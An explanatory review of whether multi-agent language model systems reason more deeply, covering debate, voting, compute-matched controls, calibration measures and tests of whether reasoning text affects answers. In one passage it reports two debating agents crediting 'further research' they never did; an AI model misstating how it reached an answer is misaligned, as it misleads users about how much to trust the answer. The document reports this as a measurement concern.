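# Do multi-agent language model systems reason more deeply, and how can better answers be told from more confident ones?

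## What multi-agent systems are and why their gains are disputed

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. Models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Each step becomes part of the text, so the model can use it to produce the next one.

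An agent is a running instance of a language model with its own instructions and its own context, which is the text it works from. Many agents also have tools such as web search. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange text before the system gives one answer. The agents may all be copies of one model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, distinguish single-agent from multi-agent systems by the number of places where reasoning happens, so an agent that rereads and corrects its own work still counts as a single-agent system.

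Companies already sell these systems. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel on the same task, and Claude's Research feature, which coordinates several instances of Claude. It is unclear whether agents that exchange text can reach answers that a single model could not reach with the same computation, or whether they only produce more text and more agreement.

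### Four designs on one question

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a school problem that illustrates the designs well. The problem asks for the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595.

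In a debate, agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise, for one or more rounds. Du and colleagues print a run in which two agents solve a word problem about counting gems. Agent 2 got the correct total, 595, in round one. Agent 1 took the emeralds to be twice "rubies minus 35", never worked out the number of rubies, tried a few values and settled on 225. In round two, given agent 2's solution, agent 1 worked out that there were 140 rubies but still got the emeralds wrong. It doubled 140 and then subtracted 35, giving 245 emeralds and a total of 560. In round three it switched to 595. Other debates assign roles. In Multi-Persona, a framework reviewed in ICLR Blogposts' *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, an "angel" and a "devil" argue opposite sides and a judge agent picks the answer.

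A planner–executor–reviewer pipeline passes work from one agent to the next. The planner writes the steps: find the rubies, double them, add everything up. The executor does the sums. The reviewer checks them and either approves the answer or sends it back.

Other systems use a coordinator to split the job among parallel workers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research and starts subagents, which search in parallel in separate contexts. The lead agent combines their findings and decides whether to start more, and a final agent adds the citations. This design suits the treasure chest problem badly because a worker assigned to the emeralds needs the number of rubies, so it must either wait for the ruby worker or repeat the same calculation. Anthropic's example of a good fit is finding the board members of every information technology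 company in the S&P 500, where no company's list depends on another's.

Majority voting takes the most common answer from several independent attempts, with no exchange between them. If five attempts give 595, 560, 595, 225 and 595, the final answer is 595. When one model makes all the attempts, the method is called self-consistency. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treats it as a debate with zero rounds. This is accurate, since every debate begins with separate answers that could be counted before any discussion.

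Researchers disagree about whether voting is a multi-agent method. Kim and colleagues count agents that never communicate, and whose outputs an aggregator merely joins together, as one kind of multi-agent system. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, classes voting among independent attempts as a single-agent method because no attempt reads another. The difference matters because, if voting alone produces the gain, "several agents beat one" is true under the first definition even though communication contributed nothing.

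### The 2023 claim

Du and colleagues first made the case for debate in a May 2023 preprint, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Gordon's MIT News article, *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models* (2023), introduced the method to the public with the proverb "Two heads are better than one".

The main experiments used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three agents each answered once and revised once, which counts as two rounds. Du and colleagues compared this debate with a single agent, with a single agent that checked its own answer, and with a majority vote among six attempts, which used as many model calls as the debate. An appendix adds a group of agents that each checked only their own answers. The scores below, from the 2024 version, are percentages of correct answers on arithmetic expressions,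 on GSM8K (a set of school maths problems) and on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects).

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
| One agent with self-check | 72.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| Vote among six attempts | 75.0 | 81.0 | 67.0 |
| Group of self-checking agents | 76.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 |

Debate scored highest on all three, and also on chess problems and biographies of computer scientists. With GPT-4 on the harder MATH problems, debate scored 56 and the vote scored 45.

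Each of the three tests in the table had only 100 questions, so a typical score has a standard error of about four points. Debate's four-point lead over the vote on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence on its own. Du and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other sets of problems, and debate led by five and eight points, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

The other weakness is that the comparison may not have given the two methods equal computation. The vote and the debate made the same number of calls and generated similar amounts of text on these tests, but debating agents must also read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula that includes this reading. By that formula, a debate with three agents and two rounds uses as much computation as six to twelve single attempts, depending on how long the question is compared with the answers. A fully matched vote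 might therefore have needed up to twelve attempts instead of six. However, Du and colleagues also tried a vote among 50 attempts, which scored 92, 85 and 67 on the three tests, while a debate among ten agents scored 96, 89 and 71.

### What could produce a gain

A multi-agent system may beat a single agent simply because it makes more attempts. If each attempt is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, at least two out of three attempts will be right about 78% of the time, without any discussion. Comparing the system with one agent answering once therefore tells us almost nothing about the effect of communication, yet early papers often offered little better. The ICLR Blogposts review notes that AgentVerse and ChatEval, two well-known frameworks, had not been compared with plain chain-of-thought on the common benchmarks.

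But voting can only return an answer that some attempt produced. Du and colleagues show three agents working out 8+14×15+20−3×26. Their first answers were 236, −214 and 210, so no vote could have returned the correct answer, 160. After one exchange, all three agents answered 160.

Du and colleagues favour the explanation that agents really do correct one another's errors. One agent's critique, or just its worked solution, exposes a fault in another's reasoning, and the other agent repairs it. They have some evidence that seeing the reasoning matters, because when agents saw only one another's final answers, the debate score on MMLU dropped from 71.1 to 63.0, no better than one agent alone. But an agent with a full solution in its context can copy it as easily as check it. In the treasure chest run, agent 1's second answer shows a real repair, because it redid the subtraction and got 140 rubies.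 Its third answer endorses agent 2's total but never explains what was wrong with the emerald rule, so the agent may have found its mistake or may have just deferred to agent 2.

More computation of any kind could also explain the gains. A second round lets every agent try the problem again, whatever it has just read, and the three agents that arrived at 160 may have redone the sum more carefully. A reflection control, in which the same agents revise for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers, would test this. The group of self-checking agents in the table comes close to such a control, and it trailed debate by about five or six points, which is evidence from small samples that communication helps. The extra computation could also go to a single agent, as a longer chain of thought. Anthropic, which sells a multi-agent product, says such systems "work mainly because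 they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

Unlike two people, who usually know different things, copies of one model with the same prompt have the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when no agent holds evidence the others lack, their conversation cannot add information about the answer. It can still help a model make better use of what it has, but so can other ways of using the computation. Which works best has to be tested, and results from 2026 are still mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) finds that multi-agent systems do better when the budget is running time, while Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, find that single agents do better when the budget is reasoning tokens.

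Discussion between agents may instead improve presentation and agreement while leaving accuracy unchanged. Du and colleagues asked two agents where the computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez was born. One answered Spain, the other Havana. After reading each other's answers, both settled on Cuba and credited "further research", though they had no search tool, only each other's text. Cuba was correct, but the same claim of research would have made a wrong answer look just as authoritative.

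### Depth and layers

People often describe multi-agent systems as reasoning more deeply. Here, depth means the length of the longest chain of reasoning steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The treasure chest problem has a depth of three, because the number of rubies is needed to find the number of emeralds, which is needed to find the total. Ten agents that all compute the number of rubies at the same time complete only the first of these steps.

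Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, represent a system's work as a graph. Each node is one agent at one moment, and the edges carry tokens forward, either within an agent or from one agent to another. Depth is the length of the longest path through this graph. They count the number of agents (width), the number of nodes (size) and the amount of communication separately, so adding agents does not by itself add depth. Their measure of depth includes every token on the path, even one that repeats an earlier result. To judge whether a system reasons more deeply, it is better to count only the steps that produce something new.

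A layer is a further pass over an answer, by the same agent or another, whether or not it changes anything. Suppose one agent works out 140, 280 and 595. A reviewer then restates the solution and approves it, an editor turns it into a tidy numbered explanation, and a final judge reads that explanation and declares it sound. The system has added three layers but no depth, since the longest chain of needed steps is still three, though the answer will probably look better. If the question also asked how to divide the gems among five sailors, an agent that took the 595 and computed 119 each would add a needed fourth step, although the first agent could have done that as well.

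Kim and colleagues found a real example of this in a test based on the game Minecraft. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Kim and colleagues judged two of the three agents redundant, because the recipe lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

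A layer that adds no depth can still be useful. For example, a reviewer that catches the faulty emerald rule corrects the answer without lengthening the reasoning chain.

"Layer" also has an older meaning in this field. A transformer, the type of neural network inside most language models, processes each token through a stack of network layers, each with an attention block, which draws on other tokens in the passage, and a block of further calculation. Developers fix the number of network layers when they build the model, and adding agents does not change it. With chain-of-thought, a model gets around this limit by writing down results and using them as input for later steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) treats deeper networks and longer chains of thought as two ways of adding serial computation, and argues that for many reasoning problems no amount of parallel computation can replace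 it. *Let Me Think!* (2025) makes a related case for one long chain of thought over many short ones.

### Why agreement looks like corroboration

Du and colleagues motivate debate with an exam question that asks for the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. A student can notice the right angle and take half of 3×4, or find an angle with the law of cosines and use it to calculate the area. If both methods give 6, the student should be more confident in the answer, because mistakes in two different methods would rarely produce the same wrong number.

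This only works while the routes are separate. In the treasure chest run, the agents answered separately only in round one, and they disagreed: one got 225 and the other 595. By round three both had 595, but agent 1 had by then read agent 2's solution twice. Their agreement is therefore only as strong as the evidence from agent 2's original answer plus whatever checking agent 1 did, which might be a lot or nothing. Even first answers are less separate than they look when the agents are copies of one model, since copies tend to make the same mistakes.

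Agents that generate their text separately can still make the same mistakes, just as two students who write in separate rooms will if they have studied the same faulty notes. Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, nevertheless assume in their model of debate that the agents' final answers are independent because each agent generates its text separately.

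The original debate experiments show that agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Du and colleagues tried two wordings of the instruction to revise, one of which pushed agents harder towards the others' opinions. On GSM8K after three rounds, that wording produced more agreement (96.1% against 92.3%) and lower accuracy. Training had a larger effect on agreement. On MMLU, debating copies of a small Llama model reached 74.3% agreement, and copies of a version trained for chat reached 100%. The appendix that reports these results gives the chat version's accuracy after debate as 47.7%. If the 100% and 47.7% figures describe the same setup, the agents agreed on every question and got more than half of them wrong.

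## How to measure correctness, confidence and depth separately

Correctness, confidence and depth each need their own measurement. Du and colleagues could see that accuracy fell as agreement rose only because they also had an answer key.

### Checking whether answers are right

Questions with one short answer, such as 595 gems or option B, are the easiest to grade because a program can compare the answer with a key. But the marking rule can still favour one method. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compares three-agent debates with a vote among the agents' first answers. The grading program marked an agent wrong whenever it could not find a final answer in the agent's text. This happened most often in the first round, so the vote lost points for formatting problems that the debate could fix in later rounds. Batra and colleagues therefore limited the comparison to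 questions on which every agent gave a readable answer in both the first and last rounds.

Some tasks have no single correct text, but a machine can still check the result. A proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Automatic tests run a program and compare its output with the expected output, but a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, used logic puzzles with software that checks both the final solution and intermediate claims, such as which number belongs in a given cell.

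Research reports and business plans need expert graders, who should see the answers in random order without knowing which system wrote them. They should score specific points, such as whether a figure is right or a source supports a claim, before they give an overall mark. Many multi-agent systems finish with an editing pass, and the experts may end up grading the editing. To prevent this, someone should put all the answers into the same format and remove any mention of agents or reviews before grading starts. If two experts grade the same sample, their disagreements show how much a mark depends on who gave it.

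Accuracy before and after a discussion can hide a lot of movement. *CRAwDAD* (2025), a study of debates between two agents about cause and effect, sorts questions by whether the answer was right before the debate and whether it was right afterwards. Answers that were right both times, or wrong both times, leave the score alone. The rest are flips:

accuracy after = accuracy before + (flips to right − flips to wrong) ÷ number of questions

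If debate corrects 40 wrong answers but also makes 38 right answers wrong, the system gains only two right answers, and that net gain is what matters for accuracy. The count should use the system's final answer, because when two of three agents are already right and the third switches to the right answer, the majority vote stays the same. Agents that simply try again will also change some answers, so these changes should be counted in the reflection control too.

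### Stated probability, agreement and wording

An agent's stated confidence is the probability it gives that its own answer is right. Researchers usually ask for it in a separate prompt after the answer, as a number from 0 to 100 or a choice from labelled levels. For a group of agents, the level of agreement is the share that give the final answer. An answer's wording also conveys confidence, as "the total is 595" sounds surer than "the total is probably 595".

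Agreement, stated confidence and assertive wording can easily change independently. Suppose three agents answer 595, 595 and 560, each stating 70% confidence. After a debate all three answer 595, so agreement has risen from two thirds to 100%, but each still states 70% confidence. An editor agent then deletes the word "probably", which makes the wording more assertive even though nobody has checked anything since the debate.

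A model's stated confidence may reflect its readiness to stand by an answer rather than an estimate of whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence, then choose whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or withdraw it. In nearly every test of four models without extended reasoning, the rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Mistaking commitment for correctness is a particular worry in debates, where agents are often told to defend a position.

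Agreement among agents depends on when it is measured. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes a panel of agents whose majority was wrong on 24 cases before any discussion. The panel was split on 16 of those, so a user could have treated the split as a warning. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong on 22 cases, and the panel was unanimous on all of them.

Wording is the hardest of the three to turn into a number. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed hedged answers to native speakers of seven languages and asked for the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have. For English answers, the average range was about 23 percentage points wide, so assigning a single number to each phrase is falsely precise. Other researchers use a language model to score how assertive a text is. Neither method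 makes hedges comparable across tasks. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) finds that models use the same hedge at very different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions.

### Scoring confidence: a worked example

In this invented example, a single agent answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and states 75% confidence in every answer. Copies of that agent then debate the questions, starting from the same answers. They correct 6 wrong answers and change 5 right answers to wrong ones, so they end with 71 right, and they state 92% confidence in every answer.

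Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. To calculate the calibration error, we sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share right. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Each system here has only one bin, so the error is 75 − 70 = 5 percentage points for the single agent and 92 − 71 = 21 for the debate.

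Using this measure on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language, Terranova and colleagues found that the probability the model computed for the answer option was the best calibrated signal, followed by agreement among repeated samples, then wording, and finally the stated number. Users of commercial models often cannot see the computed probability, which is one reason so many studies rely on the stated number.

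A low calibration error has limited value. An agent that states 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% right has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and an agent that always states 50% scores 0.25.

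- Single agent: (70 × 0.25² + 30 × 0.75²) ÷ 100 = (4.375 + 16.875) ÷ 100 = 0.2125
- Debate: (71 × 0.08² + 29 × 0.92²) ÷ 100 = (0.4544 + 24.5456) ÷ 100 = 0.2500

The debate got one more answer right and its Brier score is worse. In fact its score is exactly that of an agent that stated 50% on everything. A split that weather forecasters have long used explains where the loss comes from:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

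Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaged over all answers. Despite the name, lower reliability is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy, so it is higher when a system puts its right and wrong answers in different bins. Uncertainty is overall accuracy times the overall error rate, so it doesn't depend on confidence. The split is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same stated confidence, as they do here.

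| | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 70 | 71 |
| Stated confidence | 75% | 92% |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Reliability | 0.0025 | 0.0441 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2100 | 0.2059 |
| Brier score | 0.2125 | 0.2500 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The uncertainty term fell slightly because the debate was slightly more accurate, but the reliability term rose by ten times as much. If the debate's stated confidence had been 71% instead of 92%, its Brier score would have been 0.2059, better than the single agent's.

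AUROC, in the last row, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three right answers have confidences of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong ones have 70 and 50, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. If every answer has the same confidence, every pair ties and AUROC is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would ruin good calibration but leave AUROC unchanged.

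In Kumaran's tests of models without extended reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68, depending on the model, the questions and the rating scale. The computed probability of the chosen option had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80. One model stated 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one set, so its stated confidence could not rank most of its answers against each other. Teams can have the same problem. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), all the agents stated the same confidence in more than half of the teams built from two of the models, so it could not settle their disagreements.

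When confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, users can keep the confident answers and check the others. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when their confidence after a debate was at least 75. With a threshold of 85, they were right 75.0% of the time, but only 27.6% of the judgments met that threshold.

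Confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones well across different questions but poorly among answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, studied the probability that models assign to their whole answer. On most sets of questions, answers with higher probability were more often right. Among repeated answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness was often weak, and it was negative about as often as positive. A debate has to choose among answers to one question, so a good AUROC across a benchmark does not justify choosing the most confident agent's answer.

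### Why one more right answer is not evidence

In the invented example, 11 answers flipped, 6 from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. If discussion had no effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and 6 or more of the 11 would go from wrong to right half the time. Because 6 to 5 is the most even split possible, the usual two-sided test (McNemar's exact test) gives a p-value of 1.

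Even when debate corrects some answers and introduces no errors, the evidence that it helps can be weak if few answers change. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, debate corrected two cases and introduced no errors. The p-value is 0.50, the same as the chance that two coin tosses land the same way.

The standard error of the net gain is roughly the square root of the number of flips. For 11 flips this is about 3.3 answers, so the 95% range for the net gain runs from about −5.5 to +7.5. At the same flip rate, a gain of one percentage point would need about 4,200 questions to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, and a gain of five points would need about 170. Many flips in both directions make a small gain harder to detect, so a study should report the number of flips in each direction as well as the difference.

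When three agents answer 100 questions, their 300 answers are not independent, because the agents face the same questions and read one another's text. To account for this, Batra and colleagues resample whole questions 2,000 times, keeping all the answers to each question together, and measure how much the result varies. They also compare debate and reflection question by question, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

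### How many independent votes a group is worth

A simple formula gives the weight that agreement deserves when errors are correlated. Let n be the number of agents and ρ the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when one agent's mistake gives no information about another's and 1 when the agents are always right or wrong together. Then

effective independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n, while averaging correlated votes divides it only by the smaller number the formula gives. Three agents with an error correlation of 0.9 count as 3 ÷ 2.8, or about 1.07 votes. A hundred agents with the same correlation count as about 1.11, so adding agents barely helps.

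Some of this correlation exists without any discussion, because all agents tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Batra and colleagues found that three debating agents amount to close to a single vote. Because of this overlap, they also calculate how many votes the agents amount to on questions where the first answers differed, and compare that number with the reflection control.

The same issue arises when a system combines stated confidences. If two agents agree and each is 80% confident, treating them as independent evidence gives

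0.8 × 0.8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) found in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* that this rule made two-agent debates overconfident, because the agents partly repeat the same evidence. To correct this, they convert each agent's confidence to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of being right to the probability of being wrong), add the two, and multiply the sum by a discount fitted on separate questions. With a discount of one half, two agents that agree with 80% confidence each have a combined confidence of 80%, the same as one agent alone. The discount doesn't change the order of the answers, so it improves calibration without affecting discrimination.

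### Token counts, network layers and depth

Longer reasoning is often no better. Berdoz and colleagues gave four models 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty. Kimi K2 solved 43.8% of the puzzles and wrote about 36,300 tokens per puzzle, while GPT-5 solved 54.3% and wrote about 12,900.

Berdoz and colleagues then converted the reasoning of open models into graphs, with claims as nodes and arrows from premises to conclusions. A graph's depth is the length of its longest chain starting from a claim the model stated without support. This is close to the longest chain of steps the solution needs, but it can include chains the solution never uses. Longer texts mostly contained more checking around the solution. Depth correlated weakly and negatively with the share of correct claims (−0.26), probably because harder puzzles need longer chains and also cause more mistakes. Depth alone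 is therefore not a sign of quality. Language models also extracted the graphs imperfectly. Of 200 extracted steps that the researchers checked by hand, 75.5% were fully correct by a strict standard.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measure depth inside the network instead. As a model produces a token, each network layer revises the prediction from the one before. They calculate what the model would have predicted after each network layer, then measure how far that is from its final prediction using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. A token settles at the first network layer where this distance is 0.5 or less. They call it a deep-thinking token if it settles in the last 15% of network layers, which means layer 31 or later in a model with 36. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the response.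 Words like "and" often settle early, while the number after an equals sign tends to settle late.

The researchers tested eight model variants on four sets of hard maths and science questions, with 25 responses to each question. For each of the 32 combinations of model and question set, they sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with the groups' accuracy. The average correlation was 0.687 for deep-thinking ratio and −0.594 for token count, meaning that longer responses tended to be less accurate.

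Each correlation uses only five averages, which hide the scatter of individual responses, so the ratio is much less reliable for judging a single answer than 0.687 suggests. The groups also pool different questions, and easy questions may account for part of the correlation. A more direct test collected 48 responses to each question and held a vote among the half with the highest ratios. With one model on the AIME 2025 maths competition, this scored 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half the computation. The accuracy gain is less than one question, as the competition has only 30.

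The ratio is also a poor way to compare different systems. When Chen and colleagues set the same model to reason harder, its accuracy rose but its deep-thinking ratio fell, because it spread the work over many more tokens. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), which defines settling slightly differently, the share of tokens that settle in the last quarter of the network ranges from 33% to 85% across models. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the method flags too many tokens to identify the important ones by itself. In a pair of responses printed by Chen and colleagues, the wrong one has a lower ratio than the right one but more deep-thinking tokens. The wrong response has a ratio of 13.9% over 27,724 tokens, or about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, and the right one has a ratio of 19.0% over 3,725 tokens,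 or about 710.

If models that write long chains of thought also compute more deeply at each token, they should use more of their network layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) tested this in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Early layers mostly build new features and later layers mostly strengthen existing ones, and they treat the layer where this change happens as the model's effective depth. On competition maths, the change came at layer 46 of 64 in both the largest base model and its version trained for long reasoning. On a much easier language test, it came at layer 43 in the base model and layer 42 in the reasoning version.

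Neither long-reasoning training nor harder questions made the models use noticeably more of their network. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable; one put the smallest reasoning model's effective depth at layer 1 on school maths and layer 24 on competition maths. Still, the main result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that when they made a model reason harder, the improvement came from more text, with no extra depth per token. In a multi-agent system, too, added depth has to come from text that later steps use.

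### Cutting and replacing the text

An experimenter can test directly whether later steps use a piece of text by changing it and letting the agent continue. In the treasure chest problem, the experimenter could change "140 rubies" to "150 rubies" in an agent's working. If the answer becomes 625, the later steps used the number. If it stays at 595, either the agent noticed the error and redid the sum, or it had never relied on that line.

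Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning after each token in turn and make it answer immediately. They measure the reasoning's influence as the average distance between the answer's probability with the shortened reasoning and its probability with the full reasoning, so zero means the cuts change nothing. After they trained a small model on 40 tasks, rewarding it only for right answers, this influence score was below 0.1 on 18 of them. On tasks where the reasoning had little influence, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well as training it with reasoning.

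Reasoning can also stop affecting the answer partway through. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied cases where reasoning had clearly raised the model's confidence in its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and found that the answer usually settled abruptly, on average about halfway through the text. One model typically settled after only 13–23% of its tokens. To check this, they altered a fifth of the numbers in another model's reasoning. The answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when the altered numbers came before the settling point, compared with 95% when they came after it. In much of the later text, the model doubted and rechecked itself, with almost no effect on the answer.

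Such text is sometimes useful. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds that cutting the text after a model appears to have settled on an answer does little harm on tasks with simple answers but can remove real computation on more demanding ones. A check that finds no error may also have been worth making, even though it leaves the answer unchanged.

Replacement tests can also mislead, because a model may copy the stated answer instead of using the working. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave a small model worked solutions to school maths problems and corrupted the last third of each. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the line stating the final answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying that line. Models with about 7 billion parameters almost always failed when correct working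 ended with a wrong answer line, while a model with 32 billion followed the wrong line about 1% of the time. Garcia recommends asking the question without any working as a control, noting where the answer appears in the working, and corrupting each part of the working in turn.

The same precautions apply to messages between agents, which usually end with a final answer. Researchers can test a reviewer by replacing its critique with neutral text of the same length, or by following *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which replaces a model's reasoning with an ellipsis or inserts an error that implies the opposite answer. The sample needs many wrong first drafts, because a good reviewer changes little when the draft is right.

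### A test anyone can run

To find out whether a multi-agent system improves answers, run the same model on the same questions, with the same tools, in five conditions:

1. One agent answers once.
2. One agent gets the full system's budget and uses it for a longer chain of thought.
3. Independent attempts use that budget, and a vote picks the answer.
4. The system's agents revise alone (the reflection control).
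5. The full system runs as designed.

The budget should count tokens read as well as tokens written, so reflecting agents may need extra tokens to match a debate's total. Reports and other long answers can't be combined by vote, so experimenters should choose in advance a rule for picking one attempt, such as asking a fresh agent to select the best. Someone who doesn't know which condition produced each answer should then shuffle the answers, put them in one format and send them for grading.

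Researchers should record stated confidence, agreement and wording for both the first and final answers. They should ask about confidence in a separate prompt, worded identically in every condition. Measuring initial confidence matters because final confidence may simply carry over from it. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), confidence after debate had a correlation of 0.69 with earlier confidence and only 0.10 with correctness.

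| Accuracy result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Conditions 2 to 5 tie, and all beat one agent answering once | Extra computation helps, however the system spends it |
| The vote matches the full system, and both beat the longer chain of thought | Several attempts explain the gain, and discussion adds nothing |
| The reflection control matches the full system, and both beat the vote | A second look helps, with or without other agents' answers |
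| One agent with the full budget wins | The questions reward a single long chain, and splitting the work loses accuracy |
| The full system beats everything else | Exchange between agents, or their division of labour, adds something |

The full system could win without reasoning more deeply, so a test of depth should sort questions by how many steps they need. If the system does reason more deeply, its lead should grow with the number of steps, and corrupting one agent's intermediate result should change what the next agent concludes. An equal lead on two-step and ten-step questions would suggest that the agents are catching careless mistakes instead.

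Confidence should be interpreted alongside accuracy. If accuracy is flat, stated confidence rises and the Brier score gets worse, the discussion has only made the system more confident. If accuracy is flat but AUROC rises, the system is still useful because its confidence scores help users decide which answers to check. If confidence rises just as much in the reflection control, where agents only review their own answers, the increase comes mostly from that review rather than from agreement with other agents.

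## What theory says about adding agents

A proof about multi-agent systems holds for every model and benchmark that fits its assumptions, so it can rule out many possible explanations for a gain from adding agents. Existing proofs cover three things extra agents might add: depth, information about the answer, and belief in the right answer.

### One agent can imitate many

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues study systems whose agents divide up a long input. With w agents and N tokens of input, each agent gets about N/w tokens. At each time step, an agent writes a token for itself, sends a token to other agents, or receives one. In the graph of the system's computation, size (the number of nodes) measures total computation, depth (the longest path) roughly measures the time to reach an answer, and width is the number of agents, w. Communication is the number of steps in which an agent sends a message.

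One agent can replace any such system at the same size, up to a constant factor. The proof constructs an agent that holds the whole input and writes a label, such as "agent 3", followed by the token that agent 3 would have written. While writing for agent 3, it attends only to the tokens that agent 3 would have had in its context. It then works out whose turn is next and repeats the process. This produces two tokens for every step of the original system, so the work roughly doubles regardless of the number of agents.

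Dividing work among agents therefore can't produce an answer that one agent couldn't produce with about the same total computation. But the single agent needs a context long enough to hold all the work, and the proof assumes an ideal transformer whose attention always finds exactly the token it needs. Real models lose track of information in long texts. A factor of two is also large when comparing designs that use equal computation, so the theorem doesn't predict which design will do better.

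Debate and voting fall outside this framework because all their agents read the same question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues exclude them on the grounds that they reduce random errors without extending what the model can compute. The imitation argument should still apply to them, since one model can write every debater's turns in order.

Imitation preserves size but not depth, because the single agent writes everything in one line. Several agents can take steps at the same time, but w agents can take at most w steps at once, so

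depth ≥ size ÷ w

Adding agents can thus cut the waiting time by a factor of w at best. By the same inequality, splitting a fixed amount of computation among parallel agents shortens the longest chain of reasoning they can build. Suppose three agents debate for two rounds and each writes 500 tokens per round. They write 3,000 tokens in total, but the longest path contains only about 1,000 of them. One agent that writes 3,000 tokens can build a chain three times as long.

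Agents must also exchange messages to shorten the wait. If the number of messages a task needs doesn't grow with the number of agents, one agent can solve it in a fixed number of steps. That leaves three patterns, shown here up to constant factors, and up to a logarithmic factor for the depth of k-hop questions.

| Task | Depth | Communication | Size | Effect of splitting the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
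| Recall: find the value stored under a key | constant | constant | w | Longer inputs fit, with no extra wait |
| State tracking: follow a sequence of changes | N/w + log w | w | N | The answer arrives sooner |
| k-hop question: k look-ups, each needing the last | k | k | wk | Longer inputs fit, but the wait is no shorter |

Recall is easy because a transformer can find a matching key in one attention step. The other two patterns are clearest in small examples.

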